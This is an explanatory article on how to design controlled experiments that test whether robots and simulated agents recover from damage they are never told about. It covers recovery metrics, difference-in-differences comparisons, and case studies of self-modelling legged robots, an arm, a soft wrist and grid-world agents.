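# Testing whether an artificial agent recovers from an injury it is never told about: experiments with matched controls

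## What the experiment asks, and why one recovering agent proves little

In an injury experiment, researchers damage an artificial agent while it is working and record whether its performance recovers. The agent can be a robot, a simulated body or a program. Engineers care about recovery because machines fail in places where nobody can repair them. Recovery also interests people who study self-models, meaning an agent's internal model of its own body or workings, because it may be evidence that the agent has such a model and uses it.

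Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot at the Italian Institute of Technology, was walking across a flat floor when the motor in its rear left knee lost all power and the joint swung loose. The control program received no message about the failure. It kept receiving joint angles, the tilt of the body and its own last command fifty times a second, and the robot kept walking. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) reports this trial along with many simulated ones, in which a dead knee often pushed the robot into a three-legged gait. If the robot's forward speed dropped after such a failure and then climbed most of the way back, what caused it to climb?

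A single robot recovering once is compatible with several explanations. The controller may have worked out which joint was dead and changed its gait to suit. It was designed with that in mind. It keeps its three most recent observations, and a network uses them to reconstruct facts about the body that no sensor reports. But a controller that infers nothing could produce the same curve if its ordinary gait tolerates a limp knee. This controller was also trained with dead motors. Every simulated training run weakened one randomly chosen joint at a random moment, down to no torque at all once the controller could cope.

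An *injury* is a failure that the experimenter imposes on a working agent: a lost limb, a dead motor, a falsified sensor, a disabled internal part, or a change in a rule the agent relied on. It is *unannounced* if the agent receives no label, message, reset or other signal that it has occurred, and can detect it only through its consequences. The *feature under test* is the part or process that might explain the recovery, which in Kyon's case is the short record of past observations. A *matched control* is a version of the agent that lacks this feature but is otherwise as close as possible in size, training, information and budget. A *sham run* follows the same procedure as the injured run, but without the damage.

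### What may reach the agent

An agent that is never told about an injury may still use the injury's effects on its movement. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between a robot's planner and its motors and relies entirely on such effects. After each short burst of movement, a model of the healthy robot computes which command would have produced the observed motion. If the arm covered only half the commanded distance, the computed command is half the one sent. The program then estimates that the arm responds at half strength and scales up the next command, without any part of the loop identifying a fault.

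Falling reward is also a consequence of the injury. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to a fixed controller and gives it more weight as the reward drops below its normal level. Using reward this way is legitimate, but the agent then needs a reward signal during the run and a value for the normal level. A control without these would have less information, so the comparison would no longer test the correction alone.

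The simplest label is a list that marks each joint as healthy or faulty. Gravina and colleagues compute such a list in simulation and pass it to the *oracle*, a version of the agent that is told what failed and so shows how much recovery is possible. A reset can also act as a label. If the experimenter stops the run, disables the motor and starts again, the restart marks the moment of damage. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) disables the thrusters of a simulated floating robot partway through a run, and accordingly specifies that no reset signal accompanies the failure.

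Some cases fall between the two. Many robots could carry a torque sensor, but a reading of zero at one knee comes close to a diagnosis. (Kyon's deployed controller gets no torque readings.) A program that calls a missing tool may get an error naming the tool, which is ordinary behavior but also reveals the injury. A workable rule is that the channel must have existed before the injury and the experimenter must add nothing to it. This rule allows both the torque reading and the error message, so it determines which signals are legitimate but not how hard the problem was. To show the difficulty, experimenters have to publish a full list of the agent's inputs and give the control the same ones.

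### Tolerating damage and responding to it

Control engineers have older terms for part of this. A *passive* fault-tolerant system uses one fixed controller for both the healthy machine and the faults its designer foresaw, while an *active* one detects the fault, diagnoses it and reconfigures the controller. The spacecraft study *Development of a General Momentum Exchange Devices Fault Model* (2019) explains that a passive controller is conservative because it must come from the overlap between the solutions that suit the healthy craft and those that suit the faulty one, whereas an active scheme is only as good as its diagnosis. Passive control can still be a good choice. *Uniform Passive Fault-Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter* (2022) presents one controller, with one set of parameters, for a drone that has lost one, two or three of its four rotors. One argument for it is that an active system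 needs time to switch, and by then it may be too late to save the drone.

The corresponding terms for an experiment are *robustness*, performance that survives an injury because the agent's fixed way of acting already tolerates it, and *adaptation*, a change in how the agent acts that depends on evidence gathered after the injury. The two pairs of terms do not match exactly. An engineer could call Kyon's network passive because it stops changing once training ends. Yet its commands depend on recent observations as well as the present one, so the same posture can lead to a different movement after the knee fails. That counts as adaptation here, but only just, because the three observations span a twenty-fifth of a second. A controller that uses only the present observation also moves differently after an injury, because the body is in different positions, but its rule for turning position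 into movement stays the same. Even this distinction is not exact, because a single one of Kyon's observations includes the gap between where each joint should be and where it is.

A dip in reward followed by a rise does not prove that an agent adapted, because a robust agent can show the same pattern without adapting. Jayasinghe and colleagues froze their controllers, so that no parameter could change, and made the simulated robots 15 percent heavier in mid-run. The frozen humanoid regained half of its lost reward in 298 steps. A frozen four-legged robot took 1,950 steps to do the same and ended at its normal level. A controller that stabilises a gait keeps doing so when the body changes moderately, and reward rises as the body settles. But whether a frozen agent's reward recovers depends on the injury. When the motors of the same four-legged robot weakened to 76 percent of normal, the frozen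 controller failed to regain half the loss within 4,500 steps and settled at about 43 percent of its normal reward.

### How much came back

The usual measure is the *recovery fraction*, the share of the lost performance that the agent later regains:

R = (P − T) / (B − T)

The ratio R = (P − T)/(B − T) measures recovery, where B is the level of performance before the injury, T is the lowest level after it, and P is the plateau that performance later reaches. If a system falls from 100 to 80 and returns to 90, R is one half. Henry and Ramirez-Marquez (2010) proposed this ratio for systems of any kind in *A Generic Quantitative Approach to Resilience*, and the review *Network resilience* (2020) gives it for networks. If performance does not fall, the denominator is zero and R is undefined, which fits Henry and Ramirez-Marquez's view that a system must be disrupted before it can show resilience.

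In two of their worked cases, a system starts at 100 and ends at 90, but one falls to 80 in between and the other falls to 60. The recovery fraction R is 50 percent for the first and 75 percent for the second, even though the second had the worse decline. An agent that falls further but ends at the same level therefore gets a higher R. Reporting R without B, T and P invites readers to mistake a deeper fall for a better outcome.

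Noise is a worse problem because it can make an undamaged robot appear to recover. T is the lowest point of a fluctuating curve, so it is low partly by chance, and later values will tend to be higher. Suppose an undamaged robot's speed varies between 95 and 105 around an average of 100. Then B is 100, T is 95, P is 100 and R is 100 percent, which indicates a complete recovery. The remedy is to choose the period for averaging T in advance and to apply the same calculation to the sham runs.

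*Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviews 273 publications that plot performance before, during and after a disruption. It repeats a warning from that literature that a single number generally cannot represent the whole curve. It also cautions against summarizing many curves as one expected curve. If five of ten robots recover fully and five do not recover at all, the average shows a half recovery that no robot had.

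### Four cells

R describes a curve but doesn't show what the feature contributed. To find that out, the experimenter needs four kinds of run: the full agent and the matched control, each with the injury and with the sham. In the invented example below, scores are out of 100, and the sham scores stay flat throughout, so they can also serve as B.

| | Sham run | Injured run, lowest level | Injured run, later plateau |
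|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Matched control | 85 | 45 | 55 |

At the plateau the injury costs the full agent 10 points and the control 30. The *difference in differences* is the first effect minus the second:

D = (full injured − full sham) − (control injured − control sham) = (80 − 90) − (55 − 85) = +20

Comparing only the two injured agents would give a difference of 25 points, but five of those have nothing to do with the injury, because the full agent was already five points better when healthy. The same problem arises in the Kyon experiment. Gravina and colleagues found that their controller, which keeps a record of past observations, did better than one without a record, over five training runs each. But every robot in that test lost a motor, and the published scores cover performance under the fault. A record of recent observations could help a heavy robot on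 rough ground with noisy sensors whether or not anything is broken. Only undamaged runs of both versions would show how much of the advantage exists without the fault.

The same subtraction at the lowest level gives (50 − 90) − (45 − 85) = 0. Performance fell by the same amount in both versions, and the full agent's advantage appeared afterwards, as expected if the feature works by gathering evidence. If D had been +20 from the first moment, the feature would have made the agent more robust to the injury, which is useful but different from helping it recover. The recovery fractions in the example, 75 percent for the full agent and 25 percent for the control, also show that the full agent recovered more.

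Economists and epidemiologists know difference in differences mainly as a way to study policies that nobody assigned at random. In those studies, it depends on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, point out that random assignment makes this assumption hold, and that comparing the groups after the treatment is then enough. In an injury experiment, the experimenter can choose at random which runs get the damage. Subtracting the sham result from the injured result then gives a fair estimate of what the injury did to each version, with no need to subtract the level before the injury. The two versions must still be carefully matched, because assigning the injury at random does not make them alike in everything but the feature.

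Their other point, that the answer depends on the scale, still applies with randomisation. Suppose a full agent falls from 90 to 60 and its control from 50 to 25. The full agent lost more points, 30 against 25, so D is −5. But it kept two thirds of its performance, while the control kept half. The feature looks harmful in points and helpful in proportions, and neither scale is the true one. Experimenters should choose the scale before seeing the results and keep the two versions' healthy scores as close as possible, since the conflict between the scales shrinks as those scores converge.

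D can also be positive only because the feature lowers the healthy agent's score. Suppose the full agent scores 65 when healthy and 55 when injured, while the control scores 85 and 55. D is again +20, but the injured agent does no better than it would have without the feature. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with a "no-harm test", which requires that the added program lower an unchanged robot's success rate by no more than five percentage points. Their method passed, and the seven competing methods they measured did not. Any report of such an experiment should include all four scores, because D alone doesn't show whether the feature made the healthy agent worse.

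### Seven other ways to get the same curve

Before anyone credits the feature, these explanations have to go.

1. Robustness. The agent's fixed way of acting tolerated the damage and the curve rose as things settled. The injured control is the check: if it climbs as well as the full agent does, the feature was not needed.

2. Ordinary continued learning. An agent that is still training gets better with or without an injury, and some of the rise may be that. The full agent's sham run shows how much it would have improved anyway.

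3. Chance. Only repetition helps, over many runs and many *seeds*, that is, independent training runs from different random starting points. On a real robot arm with weakened actuation, Jayasinghe and colleagues measured 498 steps to half recovery without their correction and 401 with it, over ten trials each, with standard deviations of 244 and 186. If the trials are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a single pair of them would come out the wrong way round more than a third of the time.

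4. An information leak, meaning any channel other than the injury's natural consequences through which the agent could learn of it. The sham run catches leaks in the procedure, such as a pause or a restart, provided it goes through every motion except the damage. A label that appears only with real damage escapes the sham, and one has to inspect everything that enters the agent to find it.

5. Greater capacity. Adding a feature usually adds parameters or computing time, and the extra size may be what helps, so the control needs the same amount of both. It is also informative to vary size separately. Jayasinghe and colleagues did this under a sudden increase in friction: without the rules that restrain it, their correction failed to win back half the loss within 4,500 steps at any of three sizes, and with them it took between 189 and 339 steps on average. For Kyon, most of the gain came from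 the step from one observation to two, and longer records, which also enlarge the network, added little. That speaks against mere size.

6. A recovery routine that the experimenter starts. The recovery fraction is blind to this. Among Henry and Ramirez-Marquez's own examples is a trading firm that lost its offices on September 11, 2001 and came back because its surviving chief executive set the recovery going, with duplicate computer systems at two other sites. A script that restarts a crashed module, or switches learning on at the moment of injury, plays the chief executive's part. The control must have the same script, or nobody should.

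7. Earlier training on the same injury. If both versions rehearsed it, all four cells contain the rehearsal and the subtraction cannot expose it. The experimenter has to hold some injuries back from training and test on those.

The last item affects much of the robotics literature. *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of legged robots that carry an arm, reports that earlier work on walking with failed joints has expanded to cover more kinds of faults, but only ones the designers defined in advance. If a controller was trained with failed knee joints, it may recover from a failed knee by recognising a fault it has already practised on. This still counts as adaptation, because recognition depends on evidence gathered after the injury, but it gives no reason to expect recovery from an injury that training left out.

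It is also unclear what counts as "the same injury". RoboAda uses no data from the changed robot, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a change need not resemble anything seen before deployment. But its settings come from practice on randomly generated synthetic bodies with weakened responses, constant offsets and delays, and the problems it is meant to solve include weak joints and lagging controllers. Practising on a general family of faults is surely different from practising on the particular fault, but it is hard to say how different unless the test also includes an injury from outside that family.

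## A four-legged robot that modelled its own body, and what its controls removed

In November 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson of Cornell University described in *Science* a robot they had built that had practised no faults, so its recovery could not depend on an injury resembling one from its training. It had a rectangular body and four jointed legs driven by eight motors, and its control program started without information about how these parts fitted together. The program inferred a body plan from the way the robot tilted when it moved, then used the plan to design a gait. After the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the program inferred that the leg was shorter and designed a different gait. According to a news report by Peter Weiss, the developers considered this self-model the crucial factor in the recovery, but their controls tested a narrower claim.

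### From a tilt reading to a gait

The robot first moves its joints to randomly chosen angles, and two sensors measure how far its body tilts from side to side and from front to back. Sensors in the joints only confirm that the joints reached those angles. Tilt is therefore the program's only information about the robot's body, and many different bodies would tilt in the same way. Weiss puts the number of possible arrangements at about 100,000.

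The program keeps 15 candidate self-models, each a simulated robot with its own arrangement of limbs. Bongard (2009), in *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams*, gives the details for a robot of the same design. In simulation, each self-model repeats every action that the real robot has performed so far and receives an error score:

e = (1/2n) Σ (|Lᵢ − lᵢ| + |Fᵢ − fᵢ|)

Here n is the number of actions so far, Lᵢ and Fᵢ are the real robot's sideways and forward tilt after action i, and lᵢ and fᵢ are the self-model's. The full version also lets a self-model correct for sloping ground. The program randomly changes one number in a self-model, such as the point where a limb attaches, and keeps the change if e falls. In the 2009 version, the program repeated this 200 times for each of the 15 self-models before the robot moved again.

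The program chooses its next action by trying out possible actions on all 15 self-models and picking the one on which their predictions differ most. If some self-models predict a tilt to the left and others a tilt to the right, the real movement has to contradict some of them. The program would probably learn much less from an action on which they all agree. Bongard also penalised actions whose outcome depends on tiny details of the body, such as balancing on two legs, because a nearly correct self-model can look badly wrong when tested on them.

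After 16 cycles, the program takes the most accurate self-model and searches in simulation for a sequence of movements that moves the model forward. The real robot then performs that sequence. Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured* reports that each test movement took five seconds and that the researchers left 20 minutes between movements. At that pace, the robot spends about five hours on its 16 test movements before it tries to move forward.

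### Two variants that moved at random

The Cornell team compared this method with two variants that chose their actions at random. One performed all 16 actions first and then fitted its self-models to the results in a single batch. The other alternated between acting and modelling, as the full method did. All three versions had 16 physical actions per experiment and used similar amounts of computing, with differences of about 6 percent at most. Each used about 250,000 simulations before the damage and somewhat more afterwards. The team ran 30 experiments with each version on the intact robot and another 30 on the damaged one.

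| | Random actions, modelled in one batch | Random action in each cycle | Action chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact robot: correct body plans | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Intact robot: mean model error | 9.62 ± 1.47 cm | 9.70 ± 1.45 cm | 7.31 ± 1.22 cm |
| Damaged robot: mean error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 ± 2.98 cm | 4.55 ± 3.22 cm | 2.17 ± 0.55 cm |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. With 30 runs per version, the differences in model error, both before and after the damage, are very unlikely to be due to chance. The counts of correct body plans are weaker evidence, because two equally good methods would still produce a gap as wide as 13 against 8 about a fifth of the time. Choosing actions by disagreement also made the results after the damage much more consistent, presumably because a random draw includes informative actions in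 only some runs.

Even the random variants seem to have detected much of the injury. The damaged leg was actually 9.7 centimetres long. *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, a companion study by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, gives the upper part of its robot's leg as 9.5 centimetres and the lower part as 12.5, for a total of 22. If the robot in *Science* had the same legs, and its self-model had their length about right before the damage, then a program that missed the injury would have been wrong by about 12 centimetres. The random variants were wrong by about 5. Most of the correction would then have come from updating a self-model with new data of any kind, which all three versions did.

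The comparison therefore tested how the robot chose its actions. For the same number of physical movements, choosing them by disagreement produced a more accurate self-model. The comparison cannot show whether the robot needed a self-model to walk again, because every version had one.

### After the leg came off

All 90 experiments on the damaged robot started from the same self-model. The team ran the full method 30 times on the intact robot and took the self-model from the run in which the competing self-models agreed most closely. The program can measure this agreement itself, and across those runs, closer agreement tended to accompany more accurate self-models (rank correlation 0.425).

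Giving every version the same starting point matched them well for the period after the injury, since none could win because of what it had learned earlier. But it also gave the random variants an advantage, because in their own runs on the intact robot they had found the correct body plan only about a quarter of the time. A robot that had chosen its actions at random from the beginning would probably have done worse after the damage than the random variants in the table.

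The program's diagnosis was also made easier by a restriction. After the damage, it kept the arrangement of the limbs in its model fixed and could change only their lengths. This suits a shortened leg very well but leaves no way to represent a dead motor. All three versions had the same restriction, so it doesn't bias the comparison between them. The 90 experiments all tested one injury to one robot, so the spread of their results shows how much the search depended on luck but doesn't indicate how the method would cope with other injuries.

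There is less evidence about walking. The team used the chosen self-model to design 30 gaits for the intact robot and compared them with 30 random movement sequences. The designed gaits clearly tended to carry the robot forward, unlike the random sequences, although the distances differed somewhat from the predictions. For the damaged robot, the paper illustrates the compensating gait with an example. Scientific American describes the robot as changing from an inchworm-like movement to a hobble. The paper gives no distances for the damaged robot with either the old gait or the new one, so a recovery fraction can't be calculated from it.

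The easiest control to add would have been running the old gait on the damaged robot. This would have shown how much the injury impaired its walking and whether it could have kept using that gait. A second control would have been a new gait designed with the uncorrected self-model. If that gait had worked as well as the one designed with the corrected model, the recovery would not have depended on the diagnosis.

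Testing the self-model as a whole takes a robot that has none. It would spend its 16 physical actions on trying out gaits and keep the best one. The Cornell team argued that recovery by trial and error on a real machine takes hundreds or thousands of tests, but they relied on earlier work for this and did not run such a control. (A later study of a six-legged robot did compare this method with a search that makes no diagnosis.)

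### Who restarted the modelling?

According to the article, the robot starts modelling again if it detects unexpected sensor readings or "an external signal" caused by the change in its body. An external signal could amount to telling the robot about the injury, and the article does not specify which of the two restarted the modelling in the experiments it reports.

Some press accounts credit the robot with detecting its own injury. Ledford (2006), in *Injured robots learn to limp*, wrote that the robots sense and respond to damage without human instruction, and National Geographic's *Robo-starfish learns about itself and adapts to injuries* describes the robot as noticing that its leg has fallen off. These accounts are secondhand, and the team's other papers suggest that people were closely involved. In the companion study, Bongard and colleagues took every sensor reading by hand. For the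 2009 work, Bongard measured the tilt by hand and used a memory card to carry data between the robot and a desktop computer. The robot in *Science* had tilt sensors, so it may have needed less attention. Still, somebody probably started its 90 separate experiments, since they all began from the same saved self-model.

The program searched for a whole body plan before the damage and only for limb lengths afterwards, so something had to tell it when to switch. This signal also indicated that an injury had occurred and roughly what kind to look for. None of this undermines the comparison of the three ways of choosing actions, because they all restarted under the same conditions. But the experiments do not establish that the robot could detect its own injury, so they are not a clean case of recovery from an unannounced one.

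### Switching a self-model off

In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) used small simulated agents that move around a grid to run the kind of comparison the Cornell experiments lacked. Phua designed the agents to test what certain theories of consciousness predict about behaviour, and states that the agents are not conscious.

There are four main types of agent. A0 reacts only to what it currently sees. A1 adds a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next. B1 has a workspace of four memory slots, whose contents go to the network that selects actions. B2 also has a self-model, which receives a summary of the workspace, the recurrent memory, the agent's intended action and two measures of uncertainty. The self-model compresses these inputs, 89 numbers in total, into a summary that varies along only about two dimensions. All the agents learned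 by imitating a hand-written solver with complete information about the task.

In the first experiment, B2 had to identify a faint cue and give its confidence in the answer. Phua ran each trained agent twice, once intact and once with the self-model's output replaced by zeros. Phua calls this a "no-rewire" lesion because it leaves the route from the workspace to the agent's actions unchanged. Over 20 seeds, the lesion reduced accuracy only from 88.5 percent to 88.2 percent. But the share of the time that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 92 percent to 50 percent, which is chance.

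Much of this result follows from the wiring. The part that produces the confidence judgment reads only the self-model, so when it receives zeros it gives nearly the same answer every time, which cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The network that selects actions does not read the self-model in this experiment, so zeroing the self-model was unlikely to lower accuracy. The 92 percent shows that the self-model learned something useful about the agent's mistakes, which the wiring did not guarantee.

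The noise experiment is more informative. The agent has to remember two cues and report them later, and the cues reach it only through the workspace. Phua adds random noise to the memory slots after the agent writes to them and before it reads them. The score, L75, is the noise level at which report accuracy falls to 75 percent. At a level of 1, the noise would be as large as the normal variation in the slots.

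| | Self-model present in training | Self-model on during the test | L75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | No | About 0.04 |
| B2 | Yes | Yes | Above 0.50 |
| B2, self-model off | Yes | No | Above 0.50 |

B1 answered every report correctly without noise but was close to guessing at a noise level of 0.10. It was just as fragile when Phua trained it with standard safeguards against overfitting, or with noise in its workspace. B2 was still more than 80 percent accurate at 0.50, the highest level tested. B2 also stayed robust when Phua turned its self-model off and let the actions depend directly on the workspace. Without this control, readers would probably have credited the self-model for the difference between B1 and B2.

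Phua therefore treats the robustness as a property of the B2 family as a whole and warns against attributing it to the self-model alone. Training might be the cause, because B2 was also trained to predict whether its own answer would be right, and learning this could have changed how it stores information in the workspace. Such a change would remain after the self-model was turned off. Training B1 to make the same prediction, through a simple output of its own, would test this conjecture.

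The main comparisons use up to 20 seeds, but some of the checks on what caused the robustness are pilots with only five. In one pilot, a network that compressed the workspace without any self-model was as fragile as B1, with an L75 of 0.023, so compression alone does not seem to explain the robustness. In the same pilot, two of the five trained B2 agents fell to 75 percent accuracy at an average noise level of only 0.167, so B2's robustness varies considerably from seed to seed.

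These experiments measure robustness to noise, not recovery over time. Phua does not injure an agent partway through a task and track its accuracy afterwards, and the agents' parameters stay fixed during the tests. A study of recovery could still use the same three versions.

### Disabling a part and training without it

Neither Phua's B1 nor the B2 with its self-model off has a working self-model, yet one tolerates less than a tenth as much noise as the other. The two controls test different things. Disabling a part at test time shows whether a trained agent is using it, while training another agent without the part shows whether having it, during training as well as afterwards, leads to a better agent.

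Disabling a part of a trained agent gives a very closely matched control, because the two versions have the same parameters and training history. But the rest of the agent has learned to work with that part. If networks trained on a varying signal suddenly receive zeros, they may fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if an agent that never had the part would have managed well. In the confidence experiment, Phua reduced this problem by also replacing the self-model's output with noise or shuffled values, and the confidence judgments failed in the same way.

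In another of Phua's experiments, B1, which had learned the task with four slots, completed both memory reports in 99.5 percent of runs with all four active, in 28.1 percent with two, and never with none. The drop to 28.1 percent shows that B1 depended on the extra slots, but not that the task requires them. The task involves only two cues, so an agent trained with two slots from the start might have learned to keep one cue in each.

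Training without the part lets the rest of the agent compensate, so it is the fairer test of whether the part is worth having. But the two agents have different parameters and may also differ in size and in what they were taught, as B1 and B2 do, so this comparison needs many seeds.

An injury experiment can use both controls. If the full agent recovers and both controls fail to, the part probably matters, and the agent probably uses it during recovery. If only the agent trained without the part fails, as in Phua's noise test, the benefit came from training or from some other difference between the agents. If only the agent with the part disabled fails, the full agent relies on the part, but agents can learn to recover without it.

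The disabled version also needs its own sham run in the four-cell comparison. Ideally, its score when uninjured would be as close to the full agent's as in Phua's first experiment.

### Self-models of an arm and a soft wrist

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, replaced the explicit simulations of 2006 with a neural network that learned the shape of a robot arm from five depth cameras. Given the arm's joint angles and a point in space, the network estimates how far that point is from the arm's surface. These estimates are enough to plan movements around an obstacle without a hand-made model of the robot.

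In the damage test, the researchers unplugged the data cable of one motor, leaving the joint stuck at 90 degrees. The program detected that its self-model fitted the camera images less well than before, and searched for the joint angles that would best explain the images. One angle came out near 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. In a second test, the researchers attached a plastic stick to the arm. The inferred angles still matched the commands, so the program identified the change as one in the arm's shape. It could choose only between these two kinds of change.

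The researchers then collected about 50 new examples and continued the training, which took about eight minutes. The self-model then fit the changed arm. Chen and colleagues call this recovery, but they showed only that the model became accurate again. They did not test whether the damaged arm could perform its earlier tasks again, or compare it after the damage with an arm that had no self-model. The detection is better documented than in the Cornell work because it rests on a measured gap between the self-model and the images, but it requires the cameras to be in place after the injury.

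In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) go further by measuring performance on a task. They built a soft robotic wrist from six plastic cylinders made of an architected material, one whose internal structure is designed to give it particular properties. Here that structure is a lattice of thin struts. A camera inside the wrist measures how it is bent, and the self-model uses this to estimate the forces acting on it. Cutting or melting a strut changes the relation between bending and force, so the estimates become inaccurate.

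Before any damage to the wrist, two neural networks learn from data on healthy, cut and burned cylinders. One compresses a list of 54 possible kinds of damage into a code of three numbers. The other, W, predicts the forces from the measured pose P and such a code. The program then selects 30 representative codes, z₁ to z₃₀, and combines their predictions:

y = a₁W(P, z₁) + a₂W(P, z₂) + … + a₃₀W(P, z₃₀)

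After damage, both networks stay fixed and only the weights a₁ to a₃₀ change. The program uses ordinary least squares to choose the weights that bring y closest to a set of measured forces. For the whole wrist, this takes 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing. Across five states of the wrist, including undamaged, cut, burned and repaired, the errors were on average 49 percent smaller than those of models fitted to a different state.

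A robot arm had to slide the wrist along a curved edge, guided only by the estimated forces. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 percent of the path. The researchers then burned one cylinder and cut another. With the old weights, the damaged wrist touched the edge only briefly and failed before reaching the end. With new weights, it averaged 85 percent contact over three trials, a recovery fraction of 100 percent.

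This experiment uses an outdated self-model as its control, which the Cornell experiments did not do. The wrist fails with the old weights and succeeds with the new ones, so the update very likely restored the tracing, although there were only three trials with one combination of damage. A wrist with no self-model would be a strange control, because the arm would have no force estimates to follow.

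It is less clear that this was recovery from an unannounced injury. The networks had already learned from cuts and burns, although Avtges and colleagues deliberately left glued repairs out of the training and found that the method could adapt to those too. More importantly, fitting the new network weights requires reference forces, either from a separate force sensor or from lifting an object of known weight. The wrist does not use these measurements while it traces the edge, and the method has no step that decides when to collect them, so somebody has to know that the wrist has changed and start the fitting.

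## A six-legged robot that searches for a new gait without a diagnosis

The Cornell team's case for a self-model rested partly on how slowly a damaged robot recovers by trying one movement after another. Two years before the *Science* article, Bongard and Lipson's *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change* cited a snake robot by Mahdavi and Bentley that took 400 physical trials and nearly seven hours to regain 72 percent of its original function. *An evolutionary approach to damage recovery of robot motion with muscles* reports that the robot's makers deliberately damaged some of its shape-memory alloy muscles, and that an evolutionary algorithm, which varies solutions at random and keeps the better ones, found new ways to activate the rest. When Bongard and Lipson ran a similar algorithm on a simulated four-legged robot with a broken leg, it needed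 3,550 trials to reach 80 percent.

These percentages are shares of the original performance, not the share of the loss that was recovered. For instance, if the damaged snake could still move at 40 percent of its old speed, it regained only about half of what it had lost.

Physical trials take time, drain the battery and can make the damage worse. Differences in the number of trials also distort comparisons, since a crude method with 400 trials may do as well as a clever one with 25. Two later methods need far fewer trials and do not diagnose the damage. Both search for gaits in a simulation of the intact robot, one after the damage and the other before it.

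### Avoiding the gaits that the model gets wrong

In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) gave a six-legged robot with 18 motors a simulation of its undamaged body and never corrected the simulation. A gait that relies on a missing leg works well in this simulation but badly on the floor, while one that hardly uses that leg works about equally well in both. T-Resilience therefore searches for gaits that are fast in simulation and likely to perform the same way in reality.

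The program starts with 100 random gaits, each described by 24 numbers, and improves them in simulation over 1,000 rounds of variation and selection. Every 40 rounds it picks one gait at random, and the robot performs it for three seconds while an on-board depth camera estimates the distance covered. This gives the gait's error:

error = |distance in simulation − distance on the robot|

A regression model learns to predict the error from the simulated gait's pattern of footfalls, so the program can estimate the error for gaits the robot has never performed. The program selects for gaits that are fast in simulation, have a low predicted error and differ from the other gaits. After 25 tests, the robot tries the gait that is fastest in simulation among those with a predicted error of at most 10 centimetres. The program then keeps whichever of the performed gaits took the robot furthest.

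Koos and colleagues tested the robot intact and with each of five injuries, with five runs of each method. They also ran an ordinary hand-designed gait on every damaged robot, a control that the Cornell experiments lacked. The table gives the distance covered in three seconds. Each T-Resilience median is the hand-designed gait's distance plus T-Resilience's reported lead over it.

| | Hand-designed gait | T-Resilience | Lead over local search, equal tests | Lead over local search, equal time |
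|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 78 cm | 76 cm | 59 cm | 45 cm |
| Middle leg without power | 26 cm | 61 cm | 34 cm | 33 cm |
| Front leg shortened | 25 cm | 45 cm | 29 cm | 18 cm |
| Hind leg missing | 0 cm | 30 cm | 9 cm | 2 cm |
| Middle leg missing | 15 cm | 65 cm | 46 cm | 42 cm |
| Middle and front legs missing | 10 cm | 45 cm | 18 cm | 10 cm |

T-Resilience regained between 38 and 79 percent of the lost distance, measured against the hand-designed gait. It took about 19 minutes, and the robot was moving for about six of them.

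Local search changes the current best gait at random and keeps the change if the robot goes further. It needs little computing, so it fits about 50 tests into 20 minutes. Koos and colleagues therefore compared the methods twice, once after about 25 tests each and once after about equal time. Across the five injuries, T-Resilience covered 1.4 to 3.4 times as much ground as local search with equal tests, and 1.1 to 2.8 times as much with equal time. With equal time, the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only for the unpowered leg and the missing middle leg, though five runs per method can easily miss a real difference. A policy-gradient method, which tests 15 variations of a gait to estimate how to adjust each of its numbers, did two to three times worse than T-Resilience on the three injuries where the team tried it.

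The team also built its own version of the 2006 method, which infers the damaged body before designing a gait. With 25 test actions, the method took 250 minutes and found no working gait for any of the three injuries it was tested on. This is weak evidence about recovery, because the method also failed on the intact robot, covering about a nineteenth of T-Resilience's distance. Koos and colleagues attribute the failures to inaccurate self-models and gaits that worked only in simulation. The robot was also more complicated than Cornell's, with 18 motors instead of eight, and the program had to infer 30 properties of its body.

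The intact robot's results also affect how to interpret the other comparisons. Given the same number of tests, T-Resilience led local search by 59 centimetres on the intact robot and by 34 with an unpowered leg, so the difference in differences is −25. This figure is negative for all five injuries. T-Resilience's proportional lead is also largest on the intact robot, where it walked 4.5 times as far as local search. This is expected, because a model of the intact robot is most useful when the robot is intact. T-Resilience is a fast way to learn to walk, and it usually stays ahead after damage, but these results don't show a particular advantage in dealing with injury.

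Every search began with random gaits, so the intact runs measure learning to walk from nothing, which a healthy robot with a good gait has no reason to do. Local search also sometimes chose gaits because the camera overestimated how far they moved the robot. T-Resilience largely avoided this because an implausible reading differs from the simulation and counts as error. An uninjured robot would benefit from this too.

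The missing control is a version of T-Resilience that doesn't use the predicted error. It would search the same simulation, test 25 gaits on the robot and keep the best. Until somebody runs it, the benefit of avoiding unreliable gaits can't be separated from the benefit of having a simulation at all.

### A map of gaits made before the damage

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues moved most of the search to before the injury. Their method, Intelligent Trial and Error, first uses a simulation of the undamaged robot to build a map of different ways to walk.

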